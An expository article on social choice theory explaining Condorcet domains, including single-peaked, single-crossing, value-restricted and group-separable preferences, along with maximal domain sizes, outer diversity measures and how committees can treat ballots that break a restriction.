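Preferences based on distance along a line are both single-crossing and single-peaked. Suppose a town must put a library on a long street, at kilometre 0, 4 or 10, and residents want it as close to home as possible. Everyone who lives before the midpoint at kilometre 2 prefers site 0 to site 4, and everyone beyond it prefers site 4. Residents split in the same way at kilometre 5 between sites 0 and 10, and at kilometre 7 between sites 4 and 10. So the preferences are single-crossing when residents are ordered by where they live. They are also single-peaked, because each resident likes a site less the further it is from home in either direction.

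The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced this model in 1950, and it has become a common picture of politics, with voters and candidates at points between left and right. It is stricter than single-peakedness and single-crossing combined, because the distances must also fit together. Elkind and colleagues demonstrate this with three voters and six alternatives. In a similar example, A to F lie on a line in alphabetical order and the voters rank them as follows:

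- Voter 1: B, C, D, E, A, F
- Voter 2: D, E, C, B, A, F
- Voter 3: D, E, F, C, B, A

These rankings are single-peaked on that line and single-crossing in that order of voters. Let each letter stand for the position of that alternative. Voter 1 prefers E to A and B to C, so voter 1's position must be above (A + E)/2 and below (B + C)/2. Similarly, voter 2 must be between (C + D)/2 and (A + F)/2, and voter 3 between (B + F)/2 and (D + E)/2. The three lower limits add up to half the sum of all six positions, and so do the three upper limits. But each voter's lower limit must be smaller than their upper limit, so no positions can produce these rankings.

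### Which domains guarantee a representative voter

A domain has the representative-voter property if every group with an odd number of voters, all with rankings from the domain, includes someone whose ranking is the same as the majority ranking. *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property* (Puppe and Slinko, 2018) proves that single-crossing domains are the only domains with this property, apart from a special kind with exactly four rankings.

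One of their examples shows that in other domains, voters can produce a majority ranking that none of them holds. The domain contains the ranking A, B, C, D and three variants, each of which swaps a different neighbouring pair: B, A, C, D; A, C, B, D; and A, B, D, C. If three voters hold one variant each, two of the three oppose each swap. The majority ranking is therefore A, B, C, D, which no voter holds.

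The general proof uses the same pattern. Puppe and Slinko call two rankings in a domain neighbours if no third ranking in it agrees with both wherever they agree with each other. If a ranking has three neighbours, three voters who each hold a different one will have that ranking as their majority ranking, though none of them holds it. The representative-voter property rules this out, so in a domain with that property each ranking has at most two neighbours, and the rankings form either a chain or a ring. A chain is a single-crossing domain, and Puppe and Slinko show that a ring must contain exactly four rankings.

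The exception arises when people disagree about two separate yes-or-no questions. Suppose a council can build a steel bridge, a stone bridge or no bridge. Each member ranks both bridges above no bridge or both below it, and separately prefers steel or stone, which allows four rankings. If a majority wants a bridge and a majority prefers steel, the two majorities share at least one member, who ranks the options steel, stone, none, as the majority does. With a third question, the three majorities might have no member in common.

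The domain with three swaps still has a consistent majority ranking. Its rankings form a tree, with the ranking A, B, C, D at the centre. Placing voters' rankings on a tree so that each pair of alternatives switches order at only one link guarantees a consistent majority ranking, although there may be no voter who holds it. Placing the alternatives themselves on a tree guarantees only a majority winner.

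### One scale and few rankings

Each pair of alternatives can switch order only once along the line, so with *m* alternatives there are at most *m*(*m* − 1)/2 switches, and the voters can hold at most *m*(*m* − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings. For five alternatives the limit is 11, compared with 16 under Black's condition and 120 without any restriction. The single-crossing condition is more restrictive than necessary to avoid cycles, since Puppe and Slinko show that one can usually add rankings to even the largest single-crossing domains without making a cycle possible.

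Voters must also differ along only one scale. In the tax example that scale is earning power, and everyone dislikes work equally. Suppose a new resident can earn 14,000 but values the effort of a year's work at just 2,000. Tax rates of 20%, 40% and 60% are worth 13,200, 13,400 and 13,100 to this resident, who therefore ranks them 40%, 20%, 60%. This is the ranking that does not fit anywhere on the committee's line. On a committee with voters 1 and 4, the new resident would create a majority cycle in which 40% beats 20%, 20% beats 60%, and 60% beats 40%. Carbonell-Nicolau (2025) extends Mirrlees's model to people who differ in both earning power and tastes, but studies how taxes affect inequality rather than how people vote.

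Evidence from actual taxes also suggests that income alone does not explain how people vote on them. In 1981, Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard used the median-voter result to predict that tax rates rise as the median income falls further below the average. Berliant and Boyer report that this prediction has had limited success, and that economists responded with models in which people also care about fairness or expect to become richer. The poor fit alone does not refute single-crossing, because the prediction also depends on a single tax rate and a government that does what the median voter wants.

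## The general condition: one excluded position among every three alternatives

In the tax committee, nobody ranked the 40% rate first until a new resident did, which made a cycle possible. In a single-peaked budget committee, nobody ranks the middle budget last, and voter 3 caused a cycle by doing so. Each restriction keeps one alternative out of one position. *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (Sen, 1966) generalizes this to value restriction, which requires that every three alternatives include one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks in the middle, or one that no voter ranks last.

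Each such exclusion is called a never condition. A set of three alternatives has nine possible never conditions, one for each pairing of an alternative with a position, and a value-restricted domain satisfies at least one of the nine for every such set. The excluded position can differ between sets. Five alternatives contain ten sets of three, and a domain could exclude an alternative from first place in some of them and from last place in others.

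Sen proved that value restriction prevents majority cycles when the number of voters is odd. If all voters have strict rankings, value restriction is also necessary to prevent them, so the value-restricted domains are exactly the Condorcet domains.

### Why an excluded position prevents cycles

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Any two of these majorities share a voter, and Elkind and colleagues prove the theorem by looking at three shared voters, one from each pair of majorities.

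| The voter belongs to the majorities for | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, and B over C | A | B | C |
| B over C, and C over A | B | C | A |
| C over A, and A over B | C | A | B |

Each column contains all three letters, so every alternative comes first for one of these voters, in the middle for another and last for another. A cycle among three alternatives can therefore occur only if every never condition fails for them.

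Longer cycles need no separate condition, because each contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. With an odd number of voters, either A or C wins the vote between them. If C wins, A, B and C form a cycle, and if A wins, A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces a longer cycle of any length to a cycle of three.

### Why nothing weaker is enough

The six strict rankings of three alternatives form two groups. One contains ABC, BCA and CAB, and the other contains ACB, CBA and BAC. Within each group, moving the top alternative to the bottom turns one ranking into the next. Three voters who each hold a different ranking from the same group produce a majority cycle, so a Condorcet domain must lack at least one ranking from each group.

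In *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, Elsholtz and List (2005) show that this always amounts to a never condition. Any ranking from one group agrees with any ranking from the other in exactly one position. For example, ABC and CBA both have B in the middle, and no other ranking does, so a domain that lacks both never has B in the middle. The table gives all nine cases.

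| | ACB also missing | CBA also missing | BAC also missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ABC missing** | A never first | B never in the middle | C never last |
| **BCA missing** | C never in the middle | A never last | B never first |
| **CAB missing** | B never last | C never first | A never in the middle |

The condition is just as necessary in a larger electorate. If 50 members of a committee of 101 rank the alternatives ABC, another 50 rank them BCA, and the last member ranks them CAB, then A beats B by 51 votes to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50.

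The theorem concerns domains, so a particular profile can violate value restriction without producing a cycle. In an example from Hou (2022), *A counter example to the theorems of social preference transitivity*, three voters rank the alternatives ABC, one ranks them BCA and one CAB. Every alternative appears in every position, but the majority ranking is ABC. Hou presents this as a challenge to the claim that value restriction and related conditions are necessary. The example is consistent with the theorems, which concern whether a set of rankings avoids cycles however many voters hold each one. These three rankings produce a cycle if one voter holds each.

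Elsholtz and List, building on a result by Miller, give an exact test for a cycle in a single profile, based on how many voters hold each ranking. Two voters with opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA, cancel out in every pairwise vote. After removing as many such pairs as possible, a cycle among the three alternatives exists exactly when the remaining voters hold all three rankings of one cyclic group and no ranking has more than half of them. The test doesn't apply to a restriction that only lists the permitted rankings, because such a restriction doesn't limit how many voters hold each one. Value restriction is the weakest restriction of this kind.

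### Where the familiar restrictions fit

Single-peaked preferences, in both Black's and Arrow's versions, satisfy a never-last condition for every three alternatives. Reversing all the rankings in a single-peaked domain gives single-caved preferences, in which each voter has a least favourite point on the line and likes alternatives more the further they are from it. Residents along a road might have such preferences when choosing a site for a prison. Of any three sites, nobody ranks the middle one first.

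Single-crossing preferences can involve both never-first and never-last conditions. Suppose the voter at one end of the line ranks three alternatives ABC, and the voter at the other end ranks them CBA. Each pair switches once along the way. A and C can't switch first, since a voter who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not have a consistent ranking. That leaves two possible sequences:

- ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA, in which B never comes last.
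- ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA, in which B never comes first.

The tax committee's preferences follow the sequence in which B never comes first, where A is 60%, B is 40% and C is 20%. Puppe and Slinko call a domain peak-pit if every three alternatives in it satisfy a never-first or never-last condition. All the restrictions described so far are peak-pit except Demange's trees. In the clinic example, the three villages satisfied none of the never conditions.

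Although value restriction covers all the other cases, researchers still study the narrower conditions. According to Elkind and colleagues, value restriction avoids cycles but often provides too little structure for other purposes, such as quickly computing the result of a complicated voting rule. Gaertner (2002), in *Domain restrictions*, considers several of the broader conditions relatively easy to interpret but treats single-peakedness as central, partly because of its role in strategy-proof voting.

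### Group-separable preferences: a vote at each fork

In the council's choice among a steel bridge, a stone bridge and no bridge, no member ranked "no bridge" in the middle. The economist Ken-ichi Inada described the general pattern in 1964. Preferences are group-separable if every set of two or more alternatives splits into two groups, the same two for all voters, so that each voter ranks everything in one group above everything in the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better.

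Suppose three friends are planning a dinner and can cook cod, salmon, steak or beef stew. They all sort the dishes with the same tree, which first separates fish from beef, then cod from salmon and steak from stew. Each friend chooses the branch they prefer at each of the three forks, and these choices determine their full ranking.

| | Fish or beef | Cod or salmon | Steak or stew | Full ranking |
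|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 | fish | salmon | steak | salmon, cod, steak, stew |
| Friend 2 | fish | cod | stew | cod, salmon, stew, steak |
| Friend 3 | beef | salmon | stew | stew, steak, salmon, cod |
| Majority | fish, 2–1 | salmon, 2–1 | stew, 2–1 | salmon, cod, stew, steak |

The four dishes form six pairs, but the friends need only three votes to rank them. Any friend who prefers fish to beef prefers both fish dishes to both beef dishes, so the vote at the first fork settles four pairs. The votes at the other two forks settle one pair each. A cycle cannot occur because every combination of results gives a consistent ranking.

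None of the friends has the same ranking as the majority in this example. Friend 3 would rather eat beef but decides which fish they will have, because the other two disagree about that. If the friends only want to choose one dish, they can skip the vote between steak and stew.

The same tree explains the never-middle conditions. The first fork separates steak from cod and salmon, so each friend ranks steak either above both fish or below both. For any three alternatives in any such tree, some fork separates one from the other two, so no one ranks that one in the middle.

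The reverse doesn't hold, because some domains satisfy a never-middle condition for every three alternatives without coming from a tree. Elkind and colleagues give the rankings ABCD and CADB as an example. The four alternatives can't be divided into two groups so that each ranking places one whole group above the other. Together with their opposites, DCBA and BDAC, these rankings form a Condorcet domain, and adding any fifth ranking would make a cycle possible.

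Group-separable preferences are plausible when people consider the features of the alternatives in the same order of importance. In another example from Elkind and colleagues, voters compare cities first by continent, then by region and country. A voter can prefer either branch at each fork of the tree, so the reverse of any ranking that fits the tree also fits. Single-peaked preferences on a line, by contrast, allow only one pair of opposite rankings, which run from one end of the line to the other. A single never-middle condition may also be reasonable when one candidate is so divisive that everybody ranks him or her either first or last.

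The condition forbids a different order of importance. Suppose one friend cares most about having an expensive meal and ranks the dishes salmon, steak, cod, stew, which puts steak between the two fish. If a second friend ranks them steak, stew, cod, salmon, and a third ranks them cod, salmon, steak, stew, then salmon beats steak, steak beats cod, and cod beats salmon. The second and third friends' rankings both fit the tree, so one person with different priorities is enough to cause the cycle.

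### Even numbers of voters

With an even number of voters, the result may contain ties that don't fit into a ranking, but strict majorities still cannot cycle. Puppe and Slinko list a stronger property among the equivalent descriptions of a Condorcet domain: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, whether the number of voters is odd or even. When the number is even, there are two cases. If no voter prefers C to A, then A beats C. If some voter does, adding a copy of that voter makes the number odd. A still beats B and B still beats C, because both majorities had a margin of at least two, so Sen's theorem implies that A beats C. Since the added voter preferred C to A, A must also have beaten C before.

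As a result, at least one alternative is always unbeaten. The committee can also get a full ranking by giving its chair a casting vote, as long as the chair breaks ties according to a ranking in the domain. This has the same effect as counting the chair twice, which makes the number of votes odd.

### Voters who are indifferent

People often don't care which of two alternatives wins. Elsholtz and List explain that Sen's theorem covers such voters with two adjustments. First, if a voter likes A and B equally, and both more than C, then A and B each count as both first and middle in that voter's ranking. Second, for every three alternatives, the number of voters who prefer at least one of them to another must be odd.

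But if voters can be indifferent, value restriction is no longer necessary. Suppose three voters each rank a different one of three alternatives first and are indifferent between the other two. Every alternative then appears in every position, but there is no cycle, because every vote is a tie.

These voters have dichotomous preferences, meaning that each sorts the alternatives into at most two classes, good and bad. Dichotomous preferences never produce a cycle, however many voters there are. In a vote between A and B, everyone who puts them in the same class is indifferent, so A wins exactly when more voters consider A good than consider B good. The majority ranking therefore orders the alternatives by how many voters consider each one good.

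In 1969, Inada published a list of patterns that are safe when voters may be indifferent, and Sen and the economist Prasanta Pattanaik proved theorems about similar conditions. Hou restates both. Besides value restriction, Sen and Pattanaik used two conditions, each of which applies to three alternatives at a time:

- Extremal restriction: if some voter strictly ranks three alternatives in one order, then any voter who prefers the last of them to the first must hold exactly the opposite ranking.
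- Limited agreement: for some pair among the three, every voter considers one alternative at least as good as the other.

Dichotomous preferences satisfy extremal restriction, since no voter strictly ranks three alternatives. So do two other patterns from Inada's list. Preferences are echoic if, whenever someone ranks three alternatives in the order ABC, nobody prefers C to A. They are antagonistic if, whenever someone ranks them ABC, everyone who doesn't share that ranking either holds the opposite one or is indifferent between A and C. Suppose a hospital could be built in either of two towns or at a site halfway between them. Residents of each town rank their own town first, the halfway site second and the other town last. People from elsewhere may like the halfway site best or least, but they don't care which town gets the hospital. These preferences are antagonistic and cannot produce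 a cycle.

To see why limited agreement prevents majority cycles, suppose nobody prefers B to A. Then everyone who prefers B to C also prefers A to C, and everyone who prefers C to A also prefers C to B. So A has at least as many supporters against C as B does, and at most as many opponents. If B beats C, then A does too, which rules out a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A cycle in the other direction would require B to beat A, which is impossible because nobody prefers B to A.

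By Sen and Pattanaik's theorem, a set of rankings, with or without indifference, never leads to a cycle of strict majorities exactly when every three alternatives satisfy at least one of value restriction, extremal restriction and limited agreement. For ties to be consistent too, for any number of voters, every three alternatives must satisfy extremal restriction. This is a severe demand, because if no voter is ever indifferent, it allows at most two rankings of any three alternatives, such as ABC and CBA. In *The Method of Majority Decision*, Jain (2022) proves exact tests for single profiles in which voters may be indifferent, and derives conditions like Inada's from them.

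### Fishburn's alternating scheme

A domain may use different never conditions for different sets of three, so one can look for the combination that leaves voters the most rankings, but the conditions interact. Puppe and Slinko give an example with four alternatives, in which A never comes last among A, B and C; B never comes last among A, B and D; C never comes last among A, C and D; and D never comes last among B, C and D. Each condition can be satisfied by itself, but no ranking satisfies all four, because whichever alternative comes last overall violates one of them.

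In 1978, Charles Johnson conjectured that no Condorcet domain contains more rankings than Black's single-peaked domain. Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush found a larger one for four alternatives in 1980. According to *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026), John Craven made the same conjecture in 1992, unaware of Johnson's work and the counterexamples to it. This revived interest in the problem. Peter Fishburn found a new counterexample and then developed a general method, the alternating scheme.

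The scheme numbers the alternatives along a line. Among any three, the one with the middle number is never ranked first if its number is even, and never ranked last if its number is odd. Swapping "even" and "odd" works equally well. Under Black's condition, the middle alternative is never ranked last, whatever its number.

With four alternatives, alternative 2 is in the middle of 1, 2, 3 and of 1, 2, 4, so it never comes first in either set. Alternative 3 is in the middle of 1, 3, 4 and of 2, 3, 4, so it never comes last in either. These conditions allow two kinds of ranking:

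- 1 comes before 2, and 3 comes before 4. There are six such rankings: 1234, 1324, 1342, 3124, 3142 and 3412.
- 3 and 4 both come before 1 and 2. This adds 3421, 4312 and 4321.

The total is nine, one more than Black's condition allows. There is no obvious reason why voters' preferences would depend on whether an alternative has an odd or even number. The scheme shows how many rankings can coexist without cycles but doesn't explain why people would hold them.

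Fishburn's second method, the replacement scheme, combines two smaller Condorcet domains. It replaces one alternative from the first domain, in every ranking, with a block of alternatives in each order that the second domain allows. For example, if the friends first rank fish, beef and a vegetarian dish, they can replace "beef" with either "steak, stew" or "stew, steak". No new cycle can arise, because an alternative outside the block never comes between two alternatives inside it. Repeated replacement with two alternatives at a time produces the group-separable trees. Fishburn showed that the replacement scheme can produce larger domains than the alternating scheme when there are 16 or more alternatives.

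### The search by computer

*An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (2025) recounts that many conjectures about Condorcet domains came from small examples made by hand. Researchers have since used computers to check these conjectures systematically. *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (Akello-Egwell, Leedham-Green and colleagues, 2023) lists every maximal Condorcet domain with up to seven alternatives. A domain is maximal if adding any other ranking would make a cycle possible.

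Their program assigns a never condition to each set of three alternatives in turn. One can always number the alternatives so that the domain contains the ranking 1, 2, 3 and so on, which leaves six of the nine conditions possible for each set. Even so, six alternatives contain 20 sets of three, which gives more than three quadrillion combinations. The program therefore abandons a branch once it detects that the branch can lead only to domains that are not maximal or that repeat others with the alternatives relabeled. The results confirmed that the alternating scheme gives the largest possible domains for four to seven alternatives. For eight, another search found a domain with two more rankings than the scheme produces. Nobody yet knows the exact maximum for nine or more.

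Karpov and colleagues search for large domains by building each one from a smaller one. They noticed that, for five to seven alternatives, removing either of two alternatives from a largest domain leaves a largest domain on the rest. Their method reverses this. To get from eight alternatives to nine, it takes two copies of a large domain on eight alternatives, each lacking a different one of the nine, and checks that the copies agree on the seven alternatives they share. Together the copies determine the conditions for 77 of the 84 sets of three, so the program only has to try conditions for the other seven. On two computer clusters, this method produced the largest known domains for every number of alternatives from nine to 20.

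All of these record domains are peak-pit, although the search also allowed never-middle conditions for up to 11 alternatives. They still restrict voters heavily in some respects. In the largest known domain with 12 alternatives, only four can be a voter's first choice.

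## How much opinion each restriction excludes

Every restriction that prevents cycles leaves out some rankings, and the simplest measure of the loss is the number that remain. We can build any single-peaked ranking from the bottom up. We put one of the two ends of the line in last place, then one of the two ends of what is left in the place above it, and so on until only one alternative remains. With *m* alternatives, that takes *m* − 1 choices between two options, so Black's condition allows 2ᵐ⁻¹ rankings. A group-separable tree with two branches at every fork also allows 2ᵐ⁻¹, because it has *m* − 1 forks and the branches at each can go in either order. The largest single-crossing domains contain only 1 + *m*(*m* − 1)/2 rankings.

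| Alternatives | All rankings | Single-crossing | Single-peaked or group-separable | Largest Condorcet domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 16 | 32 | 45 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 29 | 128 | 224 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 191 | 524,288 | at least 3,155,366 |

The maximum of 224 comes from a supercomputer search by Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis (2023), in *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives*.

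As the number of alternatives grows, even the largest domains contain a rapidly shrinking share of all rankings. The share is two thirds for three alternatives and one in 180 for eight. For 20 alternatives, the largest domain that Karpov and colleagues found contains about one ranking in 770 billion. Ran Raz proved in 2000 that the maximum size for *m* alternatives grows no faster than *b*ᵐ for some constant *b*, and the domains of Karpov and colleagues show that the long-run growth factor is at least 2.198 per added alternative. The total number of rankings grows much faster. Adding a 21st alternative, for example, multiplies it by 21.

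### Why a larger domain need not leave more freedom

In the domain with 224 rankings, only four of the eight alternatives can come first and only four can come last. No two voters can hold exactly opposite rankings. The single-peaked domain has only 128 rankings, but any alternative can be a voter's favourite, and voters at the two ends of the line can disagree about every pair of alternatives.

A small domain can also be maximal, meaning that no ranking can be added without making a cycle possible. Akello-Egwell and colleagues report that maximal domains with just four rankings exist for any number of alternatives from four upwards. They also found a maximal domain of 12 rankings on five alternatives in which every voter prefers one particular alternative to another. Adding any ranking that reverses this pair would make a cycle possible.

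One could instead count the ways voters can rank a few alternatives at a time. In *Local Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2024) score a domain by the number of rankings it allows for the group of *k* alternatives that voters can rank in the fewest ways. The single-peaked domain allows 2ᵏ⁻¹ rankings of every group of *k* alternatives, and no Condorcet domain can allow more for every group once there are enough alternatives. The proof uses Ramsey's theorem, which implies that a large enough set contains *k* alternatives with the same never condition on every three of them. That condition leaves at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ ways to rank these *k*.

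The drawback is that the score depends on *k*. In an example from Karpov and colleagues, relabelled here, four voters rank eight alternatives ABCDEFGH, DCBAHGFE, FEHGBADC and GHEFCDAB. These rankings put any three alternatives in four different orders, the most that a Condorcet domain allows. At *k* = 3, this domain of four rankings therefore scores as well as the single-peaked domain, which has 128 rankings.

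### Swap distance and outer diversity

The swap distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of alternatives that they order differently. This equals the fewest swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to turn one ranking into the other. For example, "low, high, middle" is one swap from "low, middle, high" and two from "middle, low, high".

In *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains*, Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2026) use this distance to measure how well a domain covers the set of all rankings. For each possible ranking, they find the swap distance to the nearest ranking in the domain. They average these distances and divide by the number of pairs. Outer diversity is 1 minus twice the result. The domain of all rankings scores 1. A domain with a single ranking scores 0, because a random ranking disagrees with it on half of the pairs on average.

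With three alternatives, the single-peaked domain on the line low, middle, high contains four of the six rankings, each at distance 0. The other two are "low, high, middle" and "high, low, middle". Each has distance 1, because swapping the last two alternatives gives "low, middle, high" and "high, middle, low" respectively, which are both in the domain. The average distance over all six rankings is therefore 2/6, or 1/3. Dividing by the three pairs of alternatives gives 1/9, and the outer diversity is 1 − 2 × 1/9 = 7/9, or about 0.78.

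Every maximal Condorcet domain on three alternatives has the same score, since each excludes two rankings, both one swap away from an allowed ranking. The restrictions differ in score only when there are four or more alternatives.

### Eight alternatives

The next table uses results from Faliszewski and colleagues for eight alternatives, which form 28 pairs. The fourth column converts the average distance into the number of pairs that a voter with a random ranking would have to reverse.

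| Domain | Rankings | Average distance, as a share of all pairs | Pairs to reverse, out of 28 | Outer diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-separable, caterpillar tree | 128 | 0.194 | 5.4 | 0.613 |
| Group-separable, balanced tree | 128 | 0.257 | 7.2 | 0.486 |
| Largest Condorcet domain | 224 | 0.282 | 7.9 | 0.435 |
| Single-peaked | 128 | 0.284 | 8.0 | 0.432 |
| Voters and alternatives as points on a line | 29 | 0.311 | 8.7 | 0.378 |
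| Single-crossing | 29 | 0.316 | 8.8 | 0.368 |
| One ranking and its reverse | 2 | 0.384 | 10.8 | 0.232 |

(The two rows with 29 rankings are averages over randomly generated domains.)

The largest Condorcet domain does hardly better than the single-peaked one, despite its 96 additional rankings. Both group-separable domains do better than either.

A caterpillar tree separates one alternative from all the rest at each fork. A voter puts the first alternative at the top or the bottom, the second in the highest or lowest place still free, and so on. The average distance is therefore the sum of the average number of swaps for each alternative. In a random ranking, the first of eight alternatives is equally likely to be in any place, and needs 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 or 0 swaps to reach the nearer end, an average of 1.5. For the second alternative, among the remaining seven, the average is 9/7, and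 for the next four it is 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33. The last two need no swaps, so the total is about 5.4.

A balanced tree first divides the eight alternatives into two groups of four, so 16 pairs have one member in each group. A random ranking mixes the groups, so many of these pairs are in the wrong order whichever group goes on top. Choosing which group goes first therefore helps less than moving a single alternative to the nearer end of the ranking.

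An earlier measure gives the same order for the caterpillar, balanced, single-peaked and single-crossing domains. In *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores*, Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2025) consider a domain diverse if its rankings are hard to sort into a few groups of similar ones.

Some of the loss comes from the small number of rankings rather than from ruling out cycles, since no set of 128 rankings can come close to all 40,320. Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) also searched for the most widely spread sets of 2ᵐ⁻¹ rankings for up to 16 alternatives, whether or not the sets allow cycles. The outer diversity of these sets levelled off at about 0.7, not far above the caterpillar domain's 0.613 for eight alternatives.

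### Every maximal domain on six alternatives

*Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* computes the score of all 256,895 maximal Condorcet domains on six alternatives, counting domains that differ only in labels as one. The average is 0.495, with a standard deviation of 0.021. The caterpillar domain, which has 32 rankings, has the highest score, 0.649. Fishburn's domain is the largest, with 45 rankings, but scores 0.538.

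Across these domains, outer diversity correlates fairly weakly with size (0.345) and much more strongly with the number of never-middle conditions (0.714). A likely explanation is that domains without never-middle conditions are connected, at least for up to seven alternatives. In a connected domain, any ranking can be turned into any other by repeatedly swapping adjacent alternatives without leaving the domain, so the rankings tend to be similar. A never-middle condition instead means that one of three alternatives can only move directly from above the other two to below them, or the reverse.

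The correlation weights each domain in the catalogue equally, however unlikely voters are to have such preferences. Only 12 of the domains use never-middle conditions alone, and six of those are group-separable.

### What happens as alternatives multiply

The same study examines where outer diversity goes as the number of alternatives grows.

| Domain | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Single-crossing | 0 | proved |
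| Group-separable, balanced tree | 0 | proved |
| Single-peaked | 0 | conjectured |
| Group-separable, caterpillar tree | 1/2 | proved |

A limit of 0 means that the domain eventually covers the set of all rankings no better than a single ranking would. Single-crossing domains have this limit because they contain too few rankings. When there are many alternatives, almost all rankings disagree with any given one on close to half of the pairs, and the study proves that any domain whose size grows like a fixed power of *m* is too small to make up for this.

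This proof doesn't cover the single-peaked domain, because that domain grows exponentially. However, Faliszewski and colleagues estimated its outer diversity at about 0.039 for 1,000 alternatives. This means that a random ranking disagrees with the nearest single-peaked one on about 48% of all pairs, even though the domain contains 2⁹⁹⁹ rankings.

The caterpillar domain keeps half of its diversity because each alternative can go to either end. On average, an alternative passes half of the others when it moves to a fixed end of a long list, but only a quarter when it moves to the nearer end.

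*Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* also conjectures that the caterpillar domain has the highest score of all Condorcet domains for any number of alternatives. If so, with many alternatives, a random voter would have to reverse at least about a quarter of all pairs to satisfy any restriction that rules out cycles. The full enumeration supports the conjecture for six alternatives. For up to 100 alternatives, a computation confirms only that the caterpillar tree scores highest among the group-separable trees.

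### Guaranteeing only a winner

The limit of one half doesn't apply to domains that guarantee a Condorcet winner but not a full majority ranking. In the clinic example, three villages surround a junction, and every councillor ranks the junction first or second. The general version has *m* alternatives, one of them the centre, and requires only that every voter rank the centre first or second. For eight alternatives this allows 10,080 rankings, a quarter of the total, and a random voter has to reverse 2.6 pairs on average to satisfy it. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* proves that the outer diversity is 1 − 2/*m* + 4/*m*², which is 0.81 for eight alternatives and approaches 1 as *m* grows.

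The restriction is mild because it guarantees little. A voter prefers another alternative to the centre only if that alternative is the voter's favourite. The centre therefore wins unless a majority of voters share another favourite, which then wins. The condition is also harder to meet than its score indicates, since every voter must rank the same alternative first or second, however many alternatives there are.

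### Random voters and real ones

Outer diversity treats all rankings as equally likely, but in practice some are more common than others. Suppose a committee of 100 must choose a low, middle or high budget. Of its members, 45 rank the budgets low, middle, high; 45 rank them high, middle, low; and ten rank them low, high, middle. The single-peaked domain excludes only the last ten members' ranking. A group-separable domain in which nobody ranks the middle budget second excludes the rankings of the other 90. Yet both domains have an outer diversity of 7/9.

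The score measures how much a restriction would exclude if nothing were known about the opinions of a committee's members, so the committee can't use it to determine which restriction suits them. Faliszewski and colleagues recommend the caterpillar domain for numerical experiments on elections, even where it doesn't describe real preferences, because studying it may reveal phenomena that are otherwise hard to spot.

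Swap distance also gives every pair the same weight, so exchanging a voter's first and second choices counts as much as exchanging the seventh and eighth. In initial experiments, Faliszewski and colleagues got similar results with Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each alternative moves. But neither distance depends on which pairs will decide the vote.

### What to do with a ballot outside the domain

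A committee that relies on a restriction can reject a ballot that violates it, replace the ballot with the nearest allowed ranking, or accept the ballot and risk a cycle. Suppose nine members vote on the three budgets. Four rank them low, middle, high; three rank them middle, high, low; and two rank them high, low, middle, which is not single-peaked. The nearest single-peaked ranking to those two ballots is high, middle, low.

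| Treatment of the two ballots | Low or middle | Middle or high | High or low | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | low, 4–3 | middle, 7–0 | low, 4–3 | low, middle, high |
| Replace | middle, 5–4 | middle, 7–2 | high, 5–4 | middle, high, low |
| Accept | low, 6–3 | middle, 7–2 | high, 5–4 | none (cycle) |

Rejection excludes the two members' ballots and also hurts the three members who like the middle budget best. Those three submitted valid ballots, but they lose the support of the two members who also preferred high to low, and the low budget, their last choice, wins.

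Replacing the two members' ballots leaves them even worse off than discarding the ballots would. Replacement changes the order of only one pair of budgets on each ballot, but that pair decides the result, and the middle budget, their last choice, wins. This benefits only the three members whose favourite is the middle budget.

The nearest allowed ranking is usually easy to compute. For a group-separable domain, one puts first at each fork whichever branch the voter prefers in more of the pairs that the fork separates. For a single-peaked domain, Faliszewski and colleagues give a method that fills the ranking from the bottom up in a number of steps proportional to *m*². For trees of alternatives, the number of steps grows quickly with the number of branch ends.

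Sometimes there is no single nearest ranking. Suppose one of the friends planning dinner ranks the dishes cod, steak, stew, salmon. The tree requires the two fish dishes to be next to each other. "Cod, salmon, steak, stew" and "steak, stew, cod, salmon" are both two swaps away, so an arbitrary choice determines whether this person counts as preferring fish or beef.

Replacement can also distort the balance of opinion. With three budgets, both rankings that violate single-peakedness are replaced by rankings that run from one end of the line to the other. Faliszewski and colleagues found the same tendency with eight alternatives, where each of the two end-to-end rankings is the nearest allowed ranking for more random ballots than any of the others. Replacement would therefore tend to make the electorate look more extreme. In a group-separable domain, by contrast, each allowed ranking is the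 nearest one for an equal share of all possible rankings.

Accepting every ballot misrepresents nobody and causes a problem only if a cycle occurs. The committee can tell from the count whether one has, so it needs a fallback rule only for that case. It could, for example, disregard the narrowest majority, which here is the 5–4 vote for high over low. The low budget then wins, and the five members who preferred high to low are overruled.

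But members can gain by misreporting their preferences under a fallback rule. If the three members who like the middle budget best all claim to rank the budgets high, middle, low, then the high budget beats both others by 5–4, and those three get their second choice instead of their last. Members can gain this way even when everybody's preferences are single-peaked. Suppose two members rank the budgets low, middle, high; three rank them middle, high, low; and four rank them high, middle, low. If everyone votes honestly, the middle budget beats both others. But the four can create a cycle by claiming to rank the budgets high, low, middle. The narrowest majority is then the 5–4 vote for middle over high, and if the committee disregards it, the four get their favourite, the high budget.

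## Natural restrictions that fail: several dimensions, circles and economic goods

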